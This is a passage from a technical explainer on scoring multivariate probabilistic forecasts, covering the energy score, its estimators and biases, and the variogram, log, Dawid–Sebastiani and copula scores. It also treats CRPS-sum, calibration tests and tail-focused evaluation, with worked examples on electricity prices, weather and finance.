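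With $d$ components, the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt d$ times the RMSE for that day, so the average energy score of a point forecast is $\sqrt d$ times the version of RMSE that averages daily roots. For the prices above, the mean vector of the toy table has an energy score of 23.0, compared with 16.9 for the full table. On a day when the prices equaled the mean vector, the point forecast would have a perfect score of zero, better than the full table's.

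At exponent 2, the score loses all its information about uncertainty. If $\mu$ is the forecast mean and $V$ is the sum of the forecast variances of all components, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|X-y\|^2=\|\mu-y\|^2+V,\qquad \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|^2=V.$$

The two $V$s cancel, leaving $\|\mu-y\|^2$, the squared error of the mean vector. The full toy table and its mean vector now both score about 530. Any other forecast with that mean would get the same score, whatever its spread or dependence.

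The exponent also determines how much large errors count. A distance of 100 counts 100 times as much as a distance of 10 when $\beta=2$, 10 times as much when $\beta=1$ and about 3 times as much when $\beta=0.5$. Ziel and Berk mention a recommendation to use small exponents for heavy-tailed data, because the score requires $\mathbb{E}\|X\|^\beta$ to be finite. In a dissertation, Stock found through simulations that a smaller exponent typically made the energy score better at telling forecasts apart, and also derived a new strictly proper score from the limit as $\beta$ tends to zero. Scores computed with different exponents are not comparable, so a published energy score needs to come with its exponent.

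### Two samples worked by hand

Most forecasters cannot compute the two expectations exactly and estimate them from $m$ simulated vectors $x_1,\dots,x_m$. The usual estimator, which scoringrules' *Energy Score* gives for ensembles, is

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\|x_k-y\|-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i<j}\|x_i-x_j\|.$$

The second sum includes each pair of different samples once. The fair estimator divides it by $m(m-1)$ instead of $m^2$.

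Suppose the forecast consists of two samples, (0, 0) and (6, 8), and the outcome is (3, 4). Each sample is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ from the outcome, so the error term is 5. The samples are $\sqrt{6^2+8^2}=10$ apart. The usual estimator divides by $m^2$, which amounts to averaging over all four ordered pairs, including each sample paired with itself. The four distances are 0, 10, 10 and 0, so their average is 5 and the spread term is half that, 2.5. The fair estimator uses only pairs of different samples, so the average distance is 10 and the spread term is 5.

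| Forecast | Error term | Spread term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples, usual estimator | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two samples, fair estimator | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Point forecast at (0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the forecast is that only these two outcomes are possible, each with probability 1/2, the score of 2.5 is exact. Two independent draws from it would coincide half the time, so the zeros belong in the average. But if the two samples are random draws from a continuous distribution, two further draws would almost never coincide, and the zeros make the forecast look less spread out than it is.

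A score of 0 from the fair estimator does not mean that the forecast is perfect. With $\beta=1$, the fair score is the average of

$$\tfrac12\big(\|x_i-y\|+\|x_j-y\|-\|x_i-x_j\|\big)$$

over all pairs of different samples. The expression is half the length of the detour when one travels from $x_i$ to $x_j$ via the outcome. In the example, the outcome lies on the straight line between the samples, so there is no detour. The samples (−300, −400) and (306, 408) would also score 0. A distribution that wide would usually produce pairs with a long detour, however, and its average score over many cases would be poor.

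### The bias of small samples

With $\beta=1$, the usual estimator exceeds the fair one by the average distance between different samples, divided by $2m$. In the example, this difference is 10/4 = 2.5. The difference is larger for forecasts with more spread, so the usual estimator favours overconfident forecasts when $m$ is small.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate when the components are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a forecaster draws the samples from a normal distribution with the right mean and chooses its standard deviation. Under the usual estimator, the standard deviation that minimizes the expected score is 0.38 with two samples, 0.83 with ten and 0.96 with fifty, regardless of the number of components. Under the fair estimator, it is 1, the true value.

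Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* finds the same problem with the Brier score. Suppose an event has a probability of 25% and each sample is a simulated yes or no. With two samples, the usual Brier score is best on average if every sample is a no. With eight, it is best on average if each sample has a 21% chance of being a yes, which is still too low. Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the samples come from the same distribution as the outcome. With only one sample, no useful fair score exists.

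The right estimator depends on what the samples represent. If they are random draws from a model, the fair estimator gives an unbiased estimate of the score of the model's distribution. If the samples are themselves the forecast, the usual formula is appropriate. The toy table is closer to the second case, because Grothe and colleagues chose evenly spaced quantiles for each hour instead of drawing prices at random. Ferro cites a result by Bröcker that the usual CRPS rewards samples placed at evenly spaced quantile levels, which for seven samples are 1/14, 3/14 and so on.

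The fair estimator also allows comparisons between forecasts with different numbers of samples, as *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) notes, because it estimates the score that an infinitely large sample would have. Under the usual estimator, a correct forecast has an expected score 10% too high with ten samples and 2% too high with fifty, so going from ten to fifty samples would make the same model seem about 7% better.

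If all samples but one equal the outcome, the fair estimator gives the same score wherever the remaining sample is, because that sample's distance from the outcome adds as much to the score as its distances from the other samples subtract. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) describes this problem for the CRPS and uses an "almost fair" version that combines 95% of the fair score with 5% of the usual one, which penalises a stray sample.

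### Computing cost

The error term requires $m$ distances, but the spread term requires one for each pair of samples. Hirsch drew 2,500 scenarios per day, so the spread term requires about 3.1 million distances per day, or 5.7 billion for each model over the 1,831 days. In one dimension, Jordan and colleagues avoid the double sum by sorting the samples, which reduces the work from the order of $m^2$ to $m\log m$. Vectors cannot be sorted this way, so the shortcut does not work for the energy score.

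A faster method splits the samples into two halves and pairs each sample in one half with one in the other. With 2,500 independent scenarios, this takes 1,250 distance calculations. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is noisier because it uses less of the information in the sample.

Marcotte and colleagues simulated forecasts with 19 kinds of known error and calculated how often each score would detect the error from 30 outcomes. The faster estimator never did better than the full one, but its average detection rate was at most 0.11 lower, falling from 0.61 to 0.50 when every component had the wrong spread. They conclude that using the faster estimator does not harm reliability.

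Ziel and Berk describe a compromise that compares each sample with the next $K$ samples in the list, returning to the top after the last one. They recommend a small $K$ when $m$ is large. With only seven scenarios, using just a few pairs can be misleading. For the toy table, the fair estimator with all 21 pairs gives a score of 13.8. Pairing each row with the next one gives 13.6, but pairing it with the row three places down gives 16.4.

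### Units and scaling

With $\beta=1$, the energy score is in the same unit as the outcome, and doubling all forecasts and outcomes doubles the score. This is convenient for 24 prices in euros. When the components have different units, the Euclidean distance adds their squares as if the units were the same, so the choice of units can decide the ranking of the forecasts, as with MAE.

The section on MAE and RMSE gives two point forecasts of electricity demand and price. With demand in megawatts, the price errors barely affect the energy scores, which are 1,000.2 for model A and 1,100.0 for model B, so model A is better. With demand in gigawatts, the scores are 20.0 and 5.1, and model B is better.

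Dividing each component by its standard deviation in past data solves this problem, and the score stays strictly proper as long as the divisors are positive and the same for all forecasts. An evaluator may want to do this even when the units are the same, because otherwise the most volatile components dominate the score. Weather researchers often use weights instead. For example, Yang and colleagues weight the distance by latitude and by weather variable.

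Leban uses the Mahalanobis distance, which also takes account of correlations:

$$\|x-y\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{(x-y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-y)}.$$

If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of past outcomes, errors in unusual directions count more. Suppose two prices each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Missing both by 1 in the same direction gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, while missing them by 1 in opposite directions gives 4.47. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases. This scaling is useful if the differences between prices matter, for example to the owner of a battery. It is less suitable for a buyer who only cares about the total bill.

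### Growth with the number of components

The energy score grows roughly with the square root of the number of components. If all components are independent with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.56 for one component, 3.43 for 24 and 6.91 for 96. Ziel and Berk divide one version of the score by $\sqrt d$ to make different forecast horizons easier to compare. On that scale, the 19.84 that Grothe and colleagues report for 24 hourly prices becomes 4.05. Dividing by a constant does not change how models rank on the same outcomes.

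With many components, the score also becomes less sensitive to the spread of any single one. Let $A$ be the squared distance due to all the other components and $\delta$ the difference in the remaining one. If $A$ is large, the total distance is

$$\sqrt{A+\delta^2}\approx\sqrt A+\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt A}.$$

The single component enters almost as a squared difference, as it would at exponent 2, where the score depends only on the mean.

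This probably explains why, in simulations by Marcotte and colleagues with 16 to 4,096 components, the energy score was about as good as the average CRPS at detecting a wrong mean in one component but worse at detecting a wrong standard deviation. Both scores had detection rates of about 0.75 for the wrong mean. For the wrong standard deviation, the energy score's rates were 0.11 and 0.28, depending on the direction of the error, against 0.40 and about 0.7 for the average CRPS. Reporting the CRPS of each component alongside the energy score makes such errors easier to find.

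### The energy score as a training loss

Researchers increasingly use the energy score to train forecasting models as well as to evaluate them. Many neural networks turn random noise into scenarios whose probability density can't be computed, which rules out the log score. The energy score needs only samples. *ESP* (2026) uses it for this reason to train a network that generates robot movements. Each training example has only one outcome, but the average score over many examples is lowest when the network's distribution matches the real one. The spread term stops the network from producing the same scenario every time.

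Lang and colleagues tested whether the energy score is a better loss than the CRPS for a global weather model. They trained three versions of the model on data from 1979 to 2020 and compared their forecasts for 2022, with eight scenarios each. The first version minimised the almost fair CRPS at each grid point. The second minimised the fair energy score of the whole global field, separately for each weather variable. The third applied the energy score to small neighbourhoods of grid points and added the global score with a weight of 0.1. The neighbourhood score alone may not be strictly proper, because it does not measure dependence between distant places.

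Outside the tropics, the three versions performed about equally well. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version appeared best, and the version trained on the global energy score was somewhat worse than the other two. The ranking was the same whether Lang and colleagues evaluated the forecasts with the CRPS or with either energy score, so the global version did not rank first even on the score it was trained to minimise. In a further experiment with smaller models, training on the global energy score reproduced small-scale weather patterns no better than training on the CRPS. These models had a coarse grid of about one degree, and Lang and colleagues caution that the results may differ at higher resolution.

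## Scores that react to errors in dependence

The energy score may penalise a forecast very little for ignoring dependence. In *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, Pinson and Tastu (2013) worked out an extreme case with two outcomes that are always equal and follow a standard normal distribution. A perfect forecast has an expected energy score of 0.798. A forecast with the correct marginals but no correlation scores 0.857, only 7.4% higher.

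Less extreme errors carry even smaller penalties. When the true correlation was 0.8, the penalty stayed below 4% for every forecast correlation from 0 to 1, and below 2% for a forecast of 0.4. The penalty for treating perfectly correlated components as independent grows with the number of components, but was still below 15% with 300. Pinson and Tastu conjectured that the energy score can hardly distinguish between forecasts that differ only in dependence.

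The penalty is small partly because the energy score is proportional to the average CRPS over all weighted sums of the components. The independent forecast is right for each component alone and nearly right for many of the sums. It is worst for the difference between the components, which is actually always zero but has a standard deviation of 1.41 under the forecast.

### The variogram score

The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill introduced in 2015, compares the gaps between components. For a forecast $X$ and an outcome $y$, it is

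$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2.$$

The evaluator chooses the order $p$, usually 0.5, 1 or 2, and the weights $w_{ij}$, usually 1. The forecaster only has to supply simulated vectors.

If the midnight and 18:00 prices in the toy table turn out to be 40 and 70, the gap is 30, while the average gap in the seven scenarios is 21.5. With $p=1$, the squared difference between these two gaps is 72.7. The score adds up these squared differences for all pairs of hours, counting each pair twice.

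Components that move together stay closer to each other, so the gaps between them depend on their correlation. For two normal components with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average gap is 1.13 if they are independent and 0.50 if their correlation is 0.8.

The order $p$ determines how much unusually large gaps count. If the gap between the two prices were 60 instead of 30, this pair's term would be 7.5 times as large with $p=0.5$, 20 times with $p=1$ and 188 times with $p=2$. A few extreme days can therefore dominate the average score with $p=2$.

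A bias common to all components has no effect on the variogram score. Adding 10 euros to every price in the toy table would raise the buyer's bill by 40 euros in every scenario but leave all the gaps between prices the same. The score is proper but not strictly proper, so an evaluator needs another measure, such as the CRPS, to detect such a bias.

The variogram score can also miss errors in dependence. Forecast A again gives a pair of losses three equally likely scenarios, (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), and forecast B swaps the two losses in every scenario. The gaps between the two losses are 1, 1 and 2 under both forecasts, so their variogram scores of any order are equal for every outcome. But if A is correct, the expected energy score is 0.654 for A and 0.863 for B, which is 32% higher.

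Differences between components with different units have no clear meaning, so Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, standardises wind speed and temperature before scoring joint forecasts for 24 German weather stations. There are 552 pairs of stations, counting wind and temperature separately, but only 24 pairs of wind and temperature at the same station. Lakatos gives each of the 24 a weight of 23 so that the two groups have equal total weight.

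### The logarithmic and Dawid–Sebastiani scores

The logarithmic score, or log score, is $-\ln f(y)$, where $f$ is the joint forecast density. It is strictly proper. By Sklar's theorem, it splits into a part for the marginals and a part for the dependence:

$$-\ln f(y)=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln p_i(y_i)-\ln c(u_1,\dots,u_d).$$

If two forecasts have the same marginals, their log scores differ only through the copula density $c$. For two normal components with correlation $\rho$, forecasting independence raises the expected log score by $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$. This increase is 0.51 for a correlation of 0.8, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

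If a model produces only simulated vectors, an evaluator can approximate the density from the samples, but Ziel and Berk note that this becomes inefficient in high dimensions and that the result depends heavily on the approximation method.

The average log score is infinite if the forecast gave zero density to even one outcome that occurred. In *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors*, Buchner, Jobst and colleagues (2026) compared seven models for the two horizontal components of wind at 60 German stations. Their copula models had infinite log scores on three test days, and they removed these cases before averaging. This makes the average usable, but it also leaves out the copula models' worst failures.

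The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs only the forecast mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\ln\det\Sigma+(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu).$$

The first term penalises a wide forecast. The second is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the forecast mean and the outcome, computed with the forecast covariance matrix. For a normal forecast, the score is twice the log score minus a constant.

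Suppose the forecast gives two prices a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both prices exceed their means by 1, the score is −0.61. If one price is above its mean by 1 and the other is below by 1, the score is 18.3. If the forecast correlation were 0 instead, the score would be 2 in both cases.

Forecasts with the same mean and covariance always get the same Dawid–Sebastiani score, even if their distributions are otherwise very different. Forecasts A and B are one example. Ziel and Berk give another, in which someone showers at 6:00, 7:00 or 8:00 every morning, so electricity use has exactly one peak, at a random hour. A normal distribution with the same mean and covariance gets the same Dawid–Sebastiani score as the true distribution, although it does not produce exactly one peak each morning. The energy score separated the true distribution from this normal forecast and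 from six other wrong forecasts, including one with the right marginals but independent peaks, under which about 30% of mornings have no peak and 4% have three.

The covariance matrix also has to be invertible, which requires more simulated vectors than components. Lakatos has only 50 vectors for up to 129 stations, and so uses a regularised version of the score with a penalised estimate of the inverse covariance matrix.

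### Copula scores

Ziel and Berk propose to score the dependence separately by applying a multivariate score to the positions $u_i$ of the components within their marginal distributions. With the energy score, this gives the copula energy score. This score does not evaluate the marginals, so they multiply it by the average CRPS of the components to score the whole forecast.

Computing the position of an outcome requires the true marginal distribution, which nobody knows. If the forecaster's own marginals are used instead, a forecast with too wide a marginal can get a better copula score than the true distribution, because most outcomes land near the middle of that marginal. Ziel and Berk avoid this by ranking the positions of each component over the whole evaluation period and spacing them evenly. With four days, the positions become 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The method therefore cannot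 score a single day on its own.

### The CRPS of the sum

Machine-learning researchers often evaluate multivariate forecasts with CRPS-sum, which is the ordinary CRPS for the total of all components:

$$\text{CRPS}\Big(F_{\text{sum}},\ \sum_{i=1}^{d}y_i\Big).$$

Here $F_{\text{sum}}$ is the forecast distribution of the total. The score suits an electricity buyer who cares only about the total bill. For other purposes it can be misleading, because errors in different components can cancel out.

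Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022), in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, show that this can go badly wrong with daily exchange rates for eight currencies. They compared GP-Copula, a machine-learning model with a Gaussian copula, with two trivial forecasts. One forecasts every currency as the average of the eight latest exchange rates plus a little random noise. The other adds the noise to each currency's latest rate.

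| Forecast | CRPS-sum | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Average of all currencies, plus noise | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Latest rate of each currency, plus noise | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The forecast based on the average has a CRPS 48 times as high as GP-Copula's, but its CRPS-sum is 30% lower. Eight times the average equals the sum of the eight latest rates, so the forecast of the total is accurate even though the forecasts for individual currencies are far off. The forecast that uses each currency's own latest rate beats GP-Copula on all three scores, so its low CRPS-sum does not reveal a flaw in that score. The latest rate is probably a good forecast of the next one.

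Koochali and colleagues also found that CRPS-sum reacts much less to a wrong correlation when the true correlation is positive than when it is negative. Suppose two components each have a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast treats them as independent, so the forecast standard deviation of their total is 1.41. If the true correlation is −0.8, the total's actual standard deviation is 0.63, and the expected CRPS-sum is 23% higher than for a perfect forecast. If the true correlation is 0.8, the total's actual standard deviation is 1.90, and the expected CRPS-sum is only 2% higher.

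### Percentage changes and significance tests

Ziel and Berk repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with 512 forecasts of 16,384 scenarios each and confirmed that the energy score changes little in percentage terms. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by about 5%, the CRPS multiplied by the copula energy score by 12%, the variogram score by 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by 175%.

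But they also ran Diebold–Mariano tests, whose statistic is the average difference between two forecasts' scores divided by its standard error. A value beyond about 2 is usually considered significant. With a true correlation of 0, the energy score gave a statistic of about 4 or more once the forecast correlation reached thresholds of 0.4 or −0.5. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is ideal for normal distributions, was only slightly more sensitive, with thresholds of 0.4 and −0.4. The variogram score was less sensitive, at 0.6 and −0.5. The CRPS multiplied by the copula energy score had weaker test results than the energy score, although its percentage changes were more than twice as large.

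In Pinson and Tastu's extreme case, a small percentage difference in score can be strong evidence. If both outcomes are 0, the perfect forecast has an energy score of 0.330 and the independent forecast 0.367. If both are 2, the scores are 2.055 and 2.126. The scores vary widely because some outcomes are much further from the mean than others, but this affects both forecasts similarly. The difference in score averages 0.059, with a standard deviation of only 0.016. The independent forecast scores worse unless the outcomes are about four standard deviations from the mean, so a few days are enough to detect its error, provided there are enough scenarios to compute the scores accurately.

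Percentage differences also depend on arbitrary features of a score. Expressing prices in cents instead of euros adds 9.2 per component to every Dawid–Sebastiani score. This changes the percentage difference between two forecasts' scores but not the difference itself, so it doesn't affect the test.

In another simulation, Ziel and Berk chose errors in the means, variances and correlation of two normal components so that each error raised the expected log score by the same amount. The table shows the average test statistics over 256 forecasts.

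| Score | Errors in means or variances | Errors in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Sebastiani | about 5 to 9 | about 5 to 9 |
| Energy | about 3 to 8 | about 3 to 8 |
| Variogram | near 0 for means, 3 to 9 for variances | about 3 to 9 |
| CRPS | about 4 to 7 | near 0 |

The energy score was less powerful than the Dawid–Sebastiani score here, but it detected every error. Ziel and Berk recommend it as the main score because it was the only one to separate the true distribution clearly from all the alternatives throughout their simulations. However, the energy score needs many scenarios. In the shower example, the test statistics needed about 1,000 scenarios to stabilise against three of the wrong forecasts, and even 16,384 may have been too few for the hardest ones. The variogram score worked fairly well with 16 or 32.

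### A test with financial models

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, reached a different conclusion using more realistic forecasts. They fitted eight models to daily data on eight exchange rates, eight US interest rates and eight commodity indices. Once per quarter, they treated each of the eight models' forecasts in turn as the true distribution, drew 5,000 outcomes from it and scored all eight models on them.

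They measured the models' scores relative to the true model's score and calculated an error rate, the share of single outcomes for which a wrong model scored better than the true one. The error rates below are for the case where DCC-GARCH was the true model.

| Score | Average ratio to the true model's score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.23 | about 39–42% |
| Variogram, $p=0.5$ | 2.79 | 31–32% |
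| Variogram, $p=1$ | 5.30 | about 39–42% |
| Variogram, $p=2$ | 78.13 | 50–54% |

The variogram score with $p=2$ has by far the highest ratio but also the highest error rate. In one case it gave a wrong model a better score than the correct one even when averaged over 5,000 outcomes. Alexander and colleagues conclude that a high ratio is useful only if the error rate is low, and they favour the variogram score with $p=0.5$ overall.

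Ziel and Berk's objection to percentages applies to the ratios but not to the error rates. However, the error rate ignores the size of the differences. Suppose one score favours the true model by 3 on 60% of days and the wrong model by 1 on the rest, while another favours the true model by 1 on 69% of days and the wrong model by 1 on the rest. The first has a higher error rate, but its average difference is 0.71 standard deviations, against 0.41 for the second, so it would identify the true model sooner.

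Alexander and colleagues looked at averages over 100 outcomes, though they did not run Diebold–Mariano tests. With DCC-GARCH as the true model for exchange rates, the main risk when using the variogram scores with $p=0.5$ and $p=1$ was confusing it with a very similar model with constant correlations. Less similar models also sometimes got better energy scores than the true model. These averages are better evidence for the variogram score than the ratios are.

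The two studies also involve different types of error. Average daily returns are close to zero, so the financial models are unlikely to have much common bias, which the variogram score would miss. Six of the eight models use the same kind of copula and differ mainly in their marginals and in how much past data they use. The financial study therefore does not isolate errors in dependence, but it does show that the variogram score with $p=0.5$ is good at separating typical financial models.

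### Several scores on the same weather forecasts

Lakatos's study can be used to compare two forecasts that differ only in the dependence between stations. It covers wind speed at 129 German stations and temperature at 69, from April to December 2016. One forecast uses 50 evenly spaced quantiles for each station and does not model dependence. The other reorders the same quantiles according to past observations, using a refined version of the Schaake shuffle. The table shows how much worse the forecast without dependence scored and the size of the Diebold–Mariano statistic.

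| Variable | Score | Percentage worse | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | Energy | 9.3% | 103.4 |
| | Variogram, $p=1$ | 27.3% | 42.4 |
| | Regularised Dawid–Sebastiani | 500.6% | 40.7 |
| Temperature | Energy | 8.9% | 86.7 |
| | Variogram, $p=1$ | 28.6% | 34.0 |
| | Regularised Dawid–Sebastiani | 796.9% | 41.1 |

For both variables, the energy score has the smallest percentage difference and the largest test statistic. The identical marginals probably contribute to the large statistic, because they remove a source of variation in the differences.

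But the energy score is not always the most powerful. Lakatos also tests a new method that starts with a given ordering and repeatedly swaps two values at one station, keeping each swap that lowers a weighted mix of the energy and variogram scores on past data. One version, which updates the ordering daily, improved on the refined Schaake shuffle for wind speed, with test statistics of 16.8 for the energy score and 54.7 for the variogram score. The statistic for the regularised Dawid–Sebastiani score was only 1.2, so there was no clear improvement in the forecast covariances.

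Disagreement between scores can help locate an error. Correcting the marginals of the original wind forecasts without restoring the dependence improved the average CRPS from 0.976 to 0.850 and the energy score from 15.89 to 15.22, but worsened the variogram score. A forecaster who looked only at the energy score might not notice that the correction had damaged the dependence between stations.

Ziel and Berk give a similar example with monthly numbers of airline passengers. A model based on the previous 12 months had a better CRPS than one based on 13 (28.3 against 33.9) and a better energy score (120.8 against 137.5), but a worse variogram score (158,011 against 120,657). They infer that the 12-month model probably describes single months better and the correlations between months worse. They also warn against relying on the variogram score alone. A version of the 13-month model with an implausible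 pattern of alternating random shocks had a better variogram score (123,631) than the 12-month model, but its energy score (206.6) was worse than that of either original model.

### Score-based calibration tests

Average scores rank forecasts, but they do not show whether the best forecast is calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as it predicts. Buchner and colleagues check this with a method by Knüppel and colleagues that uses a score $S$ to reduce each outcome vector to one number:

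$$u=P\big(S(F,X)\le S(F,y)\big),\qquad X\sim F.$$

The value $u$ is the probability, under the forecast $F$, of an outcome that scores at least as well as the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, the values of $u$ over many cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The energy score's spread term is the same for every outcome, so only the average distance to the scenarios matters. In the toy example, this distance is 35.6 for the realised prices. Three of the seven scenarios (2, 5 and 7) have smaller average distances, between 29.4 and 32.6, so $u$ is 3/7, which is unremarkable. Too many values of $u$ near 1 would mean that outcomes tend to lie further out than the forecasts imply, because the forecasts are too narrow or biased, while too many near 0 would suggest that the forecasts are too wide.

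In Buchner and colleagues' comparison of seven wind forecasting models, a neural network had the best energy, variogram and log scores, but its values of $u$ were the least evenly spread, with too many near 1. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into 17 equal bins and added up the absolute differences between the share of values in each bin and 1/17. The total was 0.136 for the neural network and 0.019 for the best-calibrated copula model. With 56,640 independent forecasts, chance alone would produce about 0.013. The copula model's energy score was 3% worse than the network's, so the network gave better forecasts overall, but correcting its calibration might improve them further.

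A forecast needs more than an even spread to be good. In the same study, a simple model that treated the two wind components as independent had a total of 0.059, slightly better than the 0.063 of a more advanced model that included correlation. But the advanced model had a 6% lower energy score and a 9% lower variogram score.

Other tests detect particular kinds of error. Lakatos uses four histograms, each of which converts the vectors to single numbers in a different way and shows how the outcome ranks among the scenarios. When penalties for unevenness in two of these histograms were added to the swapping method, one of the two, the average-rank histogram, became about 43% more even for wind speed. But the histogram that uses energy-score distances became less even, and no method did best on all four.

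## Giving more weight to the worst cases

A forecast can have a good average score even if it occasionally fails badly. Evaluators may give such failures more weight either to penalise large misses, whatever the outcome, or to find the forecast that best predicts extreme outcomes, such as price spikes or floods. These aims differ because a forecast can also miss badly on an ordinary day, by predicting a spike that never comes.

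### The average of the worst errors

To focus on large misses, an evaluator can average only the worst share of a model's absolute errors. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025), in *ModelRadar*, call this average the expected shortfall, after the risk measure, but they compute it from past errors rather than from a forecast distribution. They also abbreviate it ES, giving that term a third meaning.

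The table compares two records of ten errors each.

| Errors | MAE | RMSE | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten errors of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nine errors of 1 and one of 11 | 2 | 3.61 | 11 |

Both records have the same MAE. The second has a higher RMSE, but RMSE still depends on all ten errors, while the average of the worst tenth depends only on the largest. If the nine errors of 1 grew to 10, that average would still be 11, although the MAE would rise from 2 to 10.1.

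*Tales from tails* (Spiliotis, Nikolopoulos and Assimakopoulos, 2019) compares two methods on 100 series from the M3 forecasting competition. Method A had a slightly lower average percentage error than method B, 12.27% against 12.42%, but its worst errors reached 80.64%, against 46.28% for B. Spiliotis and colleagues also object to measures that use only the worst cases, because such measures ignore a method's typical accuracy. Cerqueira and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting the ordinary average.

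With a joint forecast, the result depends on what counts as one case. *ModelRadar* ranks whole time series by their average error. An evaluator of hourly prices could rank days by their MAE, but a day with one error of 240 and 23 perfect hours has an MAE of 10, the same as a day on which every hour is off by 10. Ranking individual hours would make the error of 240 stand out.

### What this average rewards

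Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The table shows the long-run results of three constant forecasts.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 1.0 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 1 (mean) | 1.8 | 3.00 | 9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 5 |

The forecast of 5 has the best worst-tenth average, even though it is off by 5 every time. A lower forecast would have a larger error when the outcome is 10, and a higher one would when the outcome is 0.

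The same reasoning applies to continuous distributions. The worst-tenth average is lowest when the worst errors are equally common in both directions, so the best forecast by this measure is halfway between the 5% and 95% quantiles. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, this midpoint is 1.52, while the median is 0.69. For a symmetric distribution, the midpoint, mean and median are the same.

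When outcomes are skewed, the average of the worst errors can rank a model that correctly forecasts the median or the mean below one that forecasts neither. This average describes how badly a model has missed, but it doesn't test whether the model's median or mean forecasts are right.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Computing the usual scores only on cases where an extreme outcome occurred rewards forecasters who exaggerate the risk. Suppose the true probability of a price spike is 10% each day. On spike days, a forecaster who always gives a probability of 100% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while one who always gives 10% gets 0.81. The first forecaster's false alarms on the other 90% of days are not scored.

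Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, argue that people often judge forecasts this way in public debate because they look at them only after a disaster. The paper cites the Italian scientists whom a court convicted in 2012 for not warning of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. The Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

They demonstrate the problem with a simulation. Each day has its own mean $\mu$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3. The outcome is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and reports the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster reports the same long-run distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 1. The extremist knows $\mu$ but adds 2.5 to it. The last two columns cover only outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5%.

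| Forecaster | MAE | CRPS | MAE, extreme outcomes | CRPS, extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1.35 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.57 | 2.04 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 2.05 | 1.16 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. A proper score such as the CRPS does not prevent this, because selecting cases by their outcome makes it improper. Under the restricted score, a forecaster would do best to report the distribution of the outcome given that it is extreme, every day.

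Even a forecaster who does not exaggerate looks too cautious after such a selection. When the outcome in the simulation is 3, the perfect forecaster's mean is only 1 on average, because most outcomes that high are partly due to chance. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an example from retail. When a shop runs out of strawberries by midday, people ask whether the forecast predicted it, and on such days even a calibrated forecast tends to be too low.

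The dilemma is weaker when outcomes are easier to predict. If $\mu$ explained most of the variation in the outcome, the perfect forecaster would rank first even on the extreme cases.

Lerch and colleagues also found the effect in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. One quarter ahead, a model whose coefficients and volatility change over time had a better CRPS than a model with constant ones (0.292 against 0.330). In the roughly 10% of quarters with growth below 0.1%, the constant model scored slightly better (0.654 against 0.659). On the restricted scores, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible.

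Selecting cases by the forecast does not cause this problem. An evaluator can look at all the days with a high forecast and check whether the outcomes were as high as predicted. Selecting by outcome is also appropriate if the forecast itself is conditional on a bad outcome. For example, Koike and colleagues' score for contributions to expected shortfall uses only days with large total losses.

### The threshold-weighted CRPS

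The threshold-weighted CRPS focuses on extreme outcomes without discarding any cases. It multiplies the Brier score at each level $z$ in the ordinary CRPS by a weight $w(z)$, which the evaluator fixes in advance:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

If the weight is 1 above a threshold $t$ and 0 below it, only the levels above $t$ count.

Suppose only midnight prices above 40 matter. Two of the seven scenarios in the toy table are above 40, at 44.5 and 54.5. If the price turns out to be 30, the score is

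$$\left(\tfrac27\right)^2\cdot 4.5+\left(\tfrac17\right)^2\cdot 10=0.57.$$

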